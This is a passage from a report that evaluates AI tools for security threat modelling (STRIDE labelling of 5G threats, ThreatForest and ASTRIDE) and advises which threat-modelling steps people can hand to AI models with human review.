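| ThreatForest | Its developers at Amazon Web Services | Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025 | Quality scores from AI raters on seven sample applications |
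| ASTRIDE | Its own developers | Older, small vision models and OpenAI's gpt-oss | Progress during training, and example outputs |

STRIDE-GPT, the tool that covered 67% of the threats in the payments study, belongs in the same group. That comparison came closer to measuring recall, but the researchers treated their own list of threats as complete.

#### Sorting threats into categories

Pourhanifeh and colleagues gave the models short descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which of STRIDE's six categories applied to each. They took the correct answers from an earlier study of 5G security. They combined the eight models with different settings and instructions to make 52 configurations.

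They scored the answers with F1, a measure that is high only when precision and recall are both high, and reduced the score when a model gave unusable answers. The best configuration scored 68.75%, choosing 11 of the 14 correct labels and seven wrong ones.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because only eight of the 52 configurations had a higher F1 score than choosing every label would give. There were 36 possible labels, six for each threat, and 14 were correct, so choosing all 36 would give a recall of 100%, a precision of 39% and an F1 score of 56%.

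Larger models generally did better, and examples in the instructions usually helped them. Extra training on cybersecurity or telecommunications text did not reliably help. Some models invented categories or gave explanations that contradicted their labels. None expressed uncertainty, so a confident tone did not indicate whether an answer was right.

The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Six threats is also a very small sample, and experts can disagree about STRIDE labels. A wrong label often does little harm. If a tool correctly describes the theft of customer records but calls it tampering, the developer can still address the threat.

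#### ThreatForest

ThreatForest comes closer to automating the whole process. It reads an application's source code, lists threats, builds an attack tree for each one, matches the steps to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and suggests controls. A person can correct its work at three points.

Leo and colleagues ran ThreatForest on seven sample applications, including a chatbot and a travel booking system. Three AI raters scored the results, and a fourth AI model could lower a score if it found a specific fault. On their scale, 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good. The researchers also asked the model that ThreatForest uses to produce everything in a single attempt, without the separate stages.

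| | ThreatForest | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Threat descriptions | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matching steps to techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Suggested controls | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Average attack steps per application | about 240 | 87 |
| Average cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The single attempt scored higher on three of the four measures and cost about a sixth as much. ThreatForest scored low on matching because it left that step to a smaller program that compares the wording of two texts. The language model did much better when it chose the technique itself.

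ThreatForest's advantage is that it produces more steps, but these are useful only if they are real and relevant. Its threat descriptions most often went wrong by exaggerating or by mentioning components that the application didn't have. It also produced exactly 12 threats for each of the seven applications, which suggests that the number depends more on the tool than on how risky the application is.

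No one compared ThreatForest's results with a list of known threats, so the evaluation doesn't show how many it missed. The scores also came from AI raters, with human review as an optional later check. When a model from another company scored a sample, it was usually within one grade of the original raters but gave the same grade only about half the time. Even when two AI models agree, both can overlook the same mistake.

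Leo and colleagues compare a run of under ten minutes with the days that a manual analysis can take. But someone still has to review the result, and reviewing 240 steps at one minute each would take four hours. That may still be worthwhile for a company that would otherwise do no threat modelling.

#### ASTRIDE

The evidence for ASTRIDE is much weaker. Bandara and colleagues trained its vision models on about 1,200 automatically generated records of diagrams and threats, and report how the models' errors fell during training. In one of the before-and-after examples they show, a model found only prompt injection before training, but also found poisoned context and unsafe use of tools afterwards.

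The ASTRIDE paper concludes that ASTRIDE significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification, but it gives no figures for precision or recall. Both could have been calculated from the sixth of the records, about 200, that were set aside for testing. The training results also show signs of *overfitting*, where a model learns its training examples too closely and may do worse on new ones.

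A tool that reads only a diagram cannot check whether the diagram is correct, even if it scores well on generated diagrams. Given OpenClaw's published diagram, for example, it could easily make the same mistake about the sandbox that a careful human reader might make.

#### Testing a current model

None of these three evaluations used a model from late 2026. Models have improved a great deal, so the best current ones would probably score higher. A company that wants to use a newer model can test it on a copy of its own system.

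The tester could add ten known problems, such as an unnecessary database permission and a password in a readable file, then run the model five times without mentioning them. They would count how many of the ten it finds each time and how many of its other findings are real. A published example such as *MATRA*'s booking company would make a poor test, because the answers may be in a newer model's training data. A good result would still be evidence only about the kinds of problem the tester added.

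### Which steps can AI tools take over?

The evidence best supports using AI tools for first drafts. In the ThreatForest study, a model from 2025 wrote threat descriptions and controls for little more than a dollar, and raters judged them about "good" on average. A company could reasonably use a current model to suggest threats, draft attack trees and match steps to a catalogue. A knowledgeable reviewer can delete wrong suggestions before anyone acts on them.

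AI tools can also provide a second list of threats to compare with a person's. This works better if the analyst finishes their own list first, because a long, tidy AI list could make them feel that nothing is missing. Running the same model twice is a poor substitute for two independent analysts, since both runs may miss the same threats.

A person should still check the map of the system. A model could help by reading settings or drawing a first diagram from code. But the code may not show that the developer switched off a protection last month, or that staff forward customers' emails to the agent from a personal account, so someone has to know these things.

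For now, a person also has to decide which suggested threats are real. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes a planned experiment with practitioners to test whether a language model's advice helps with this. Until there are good results, a reviewer should treat a model's explanation as a suggestion of what to check. For example, if the explanation is that the agent can delete bookings, the reviewer can try this on a test copy.

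Rating a harm's impact depends even more on knowledge of the organisation. A model can predict that losing the booking database would be serious, but perhaps only the owner knows that most of the year's income arrives in one week in July, or that one customer's contract would end after a leak. A model can generate useful questions about such things and draft a rating from the answers. The owner should then correct the rating and decide whether to accept the risk.
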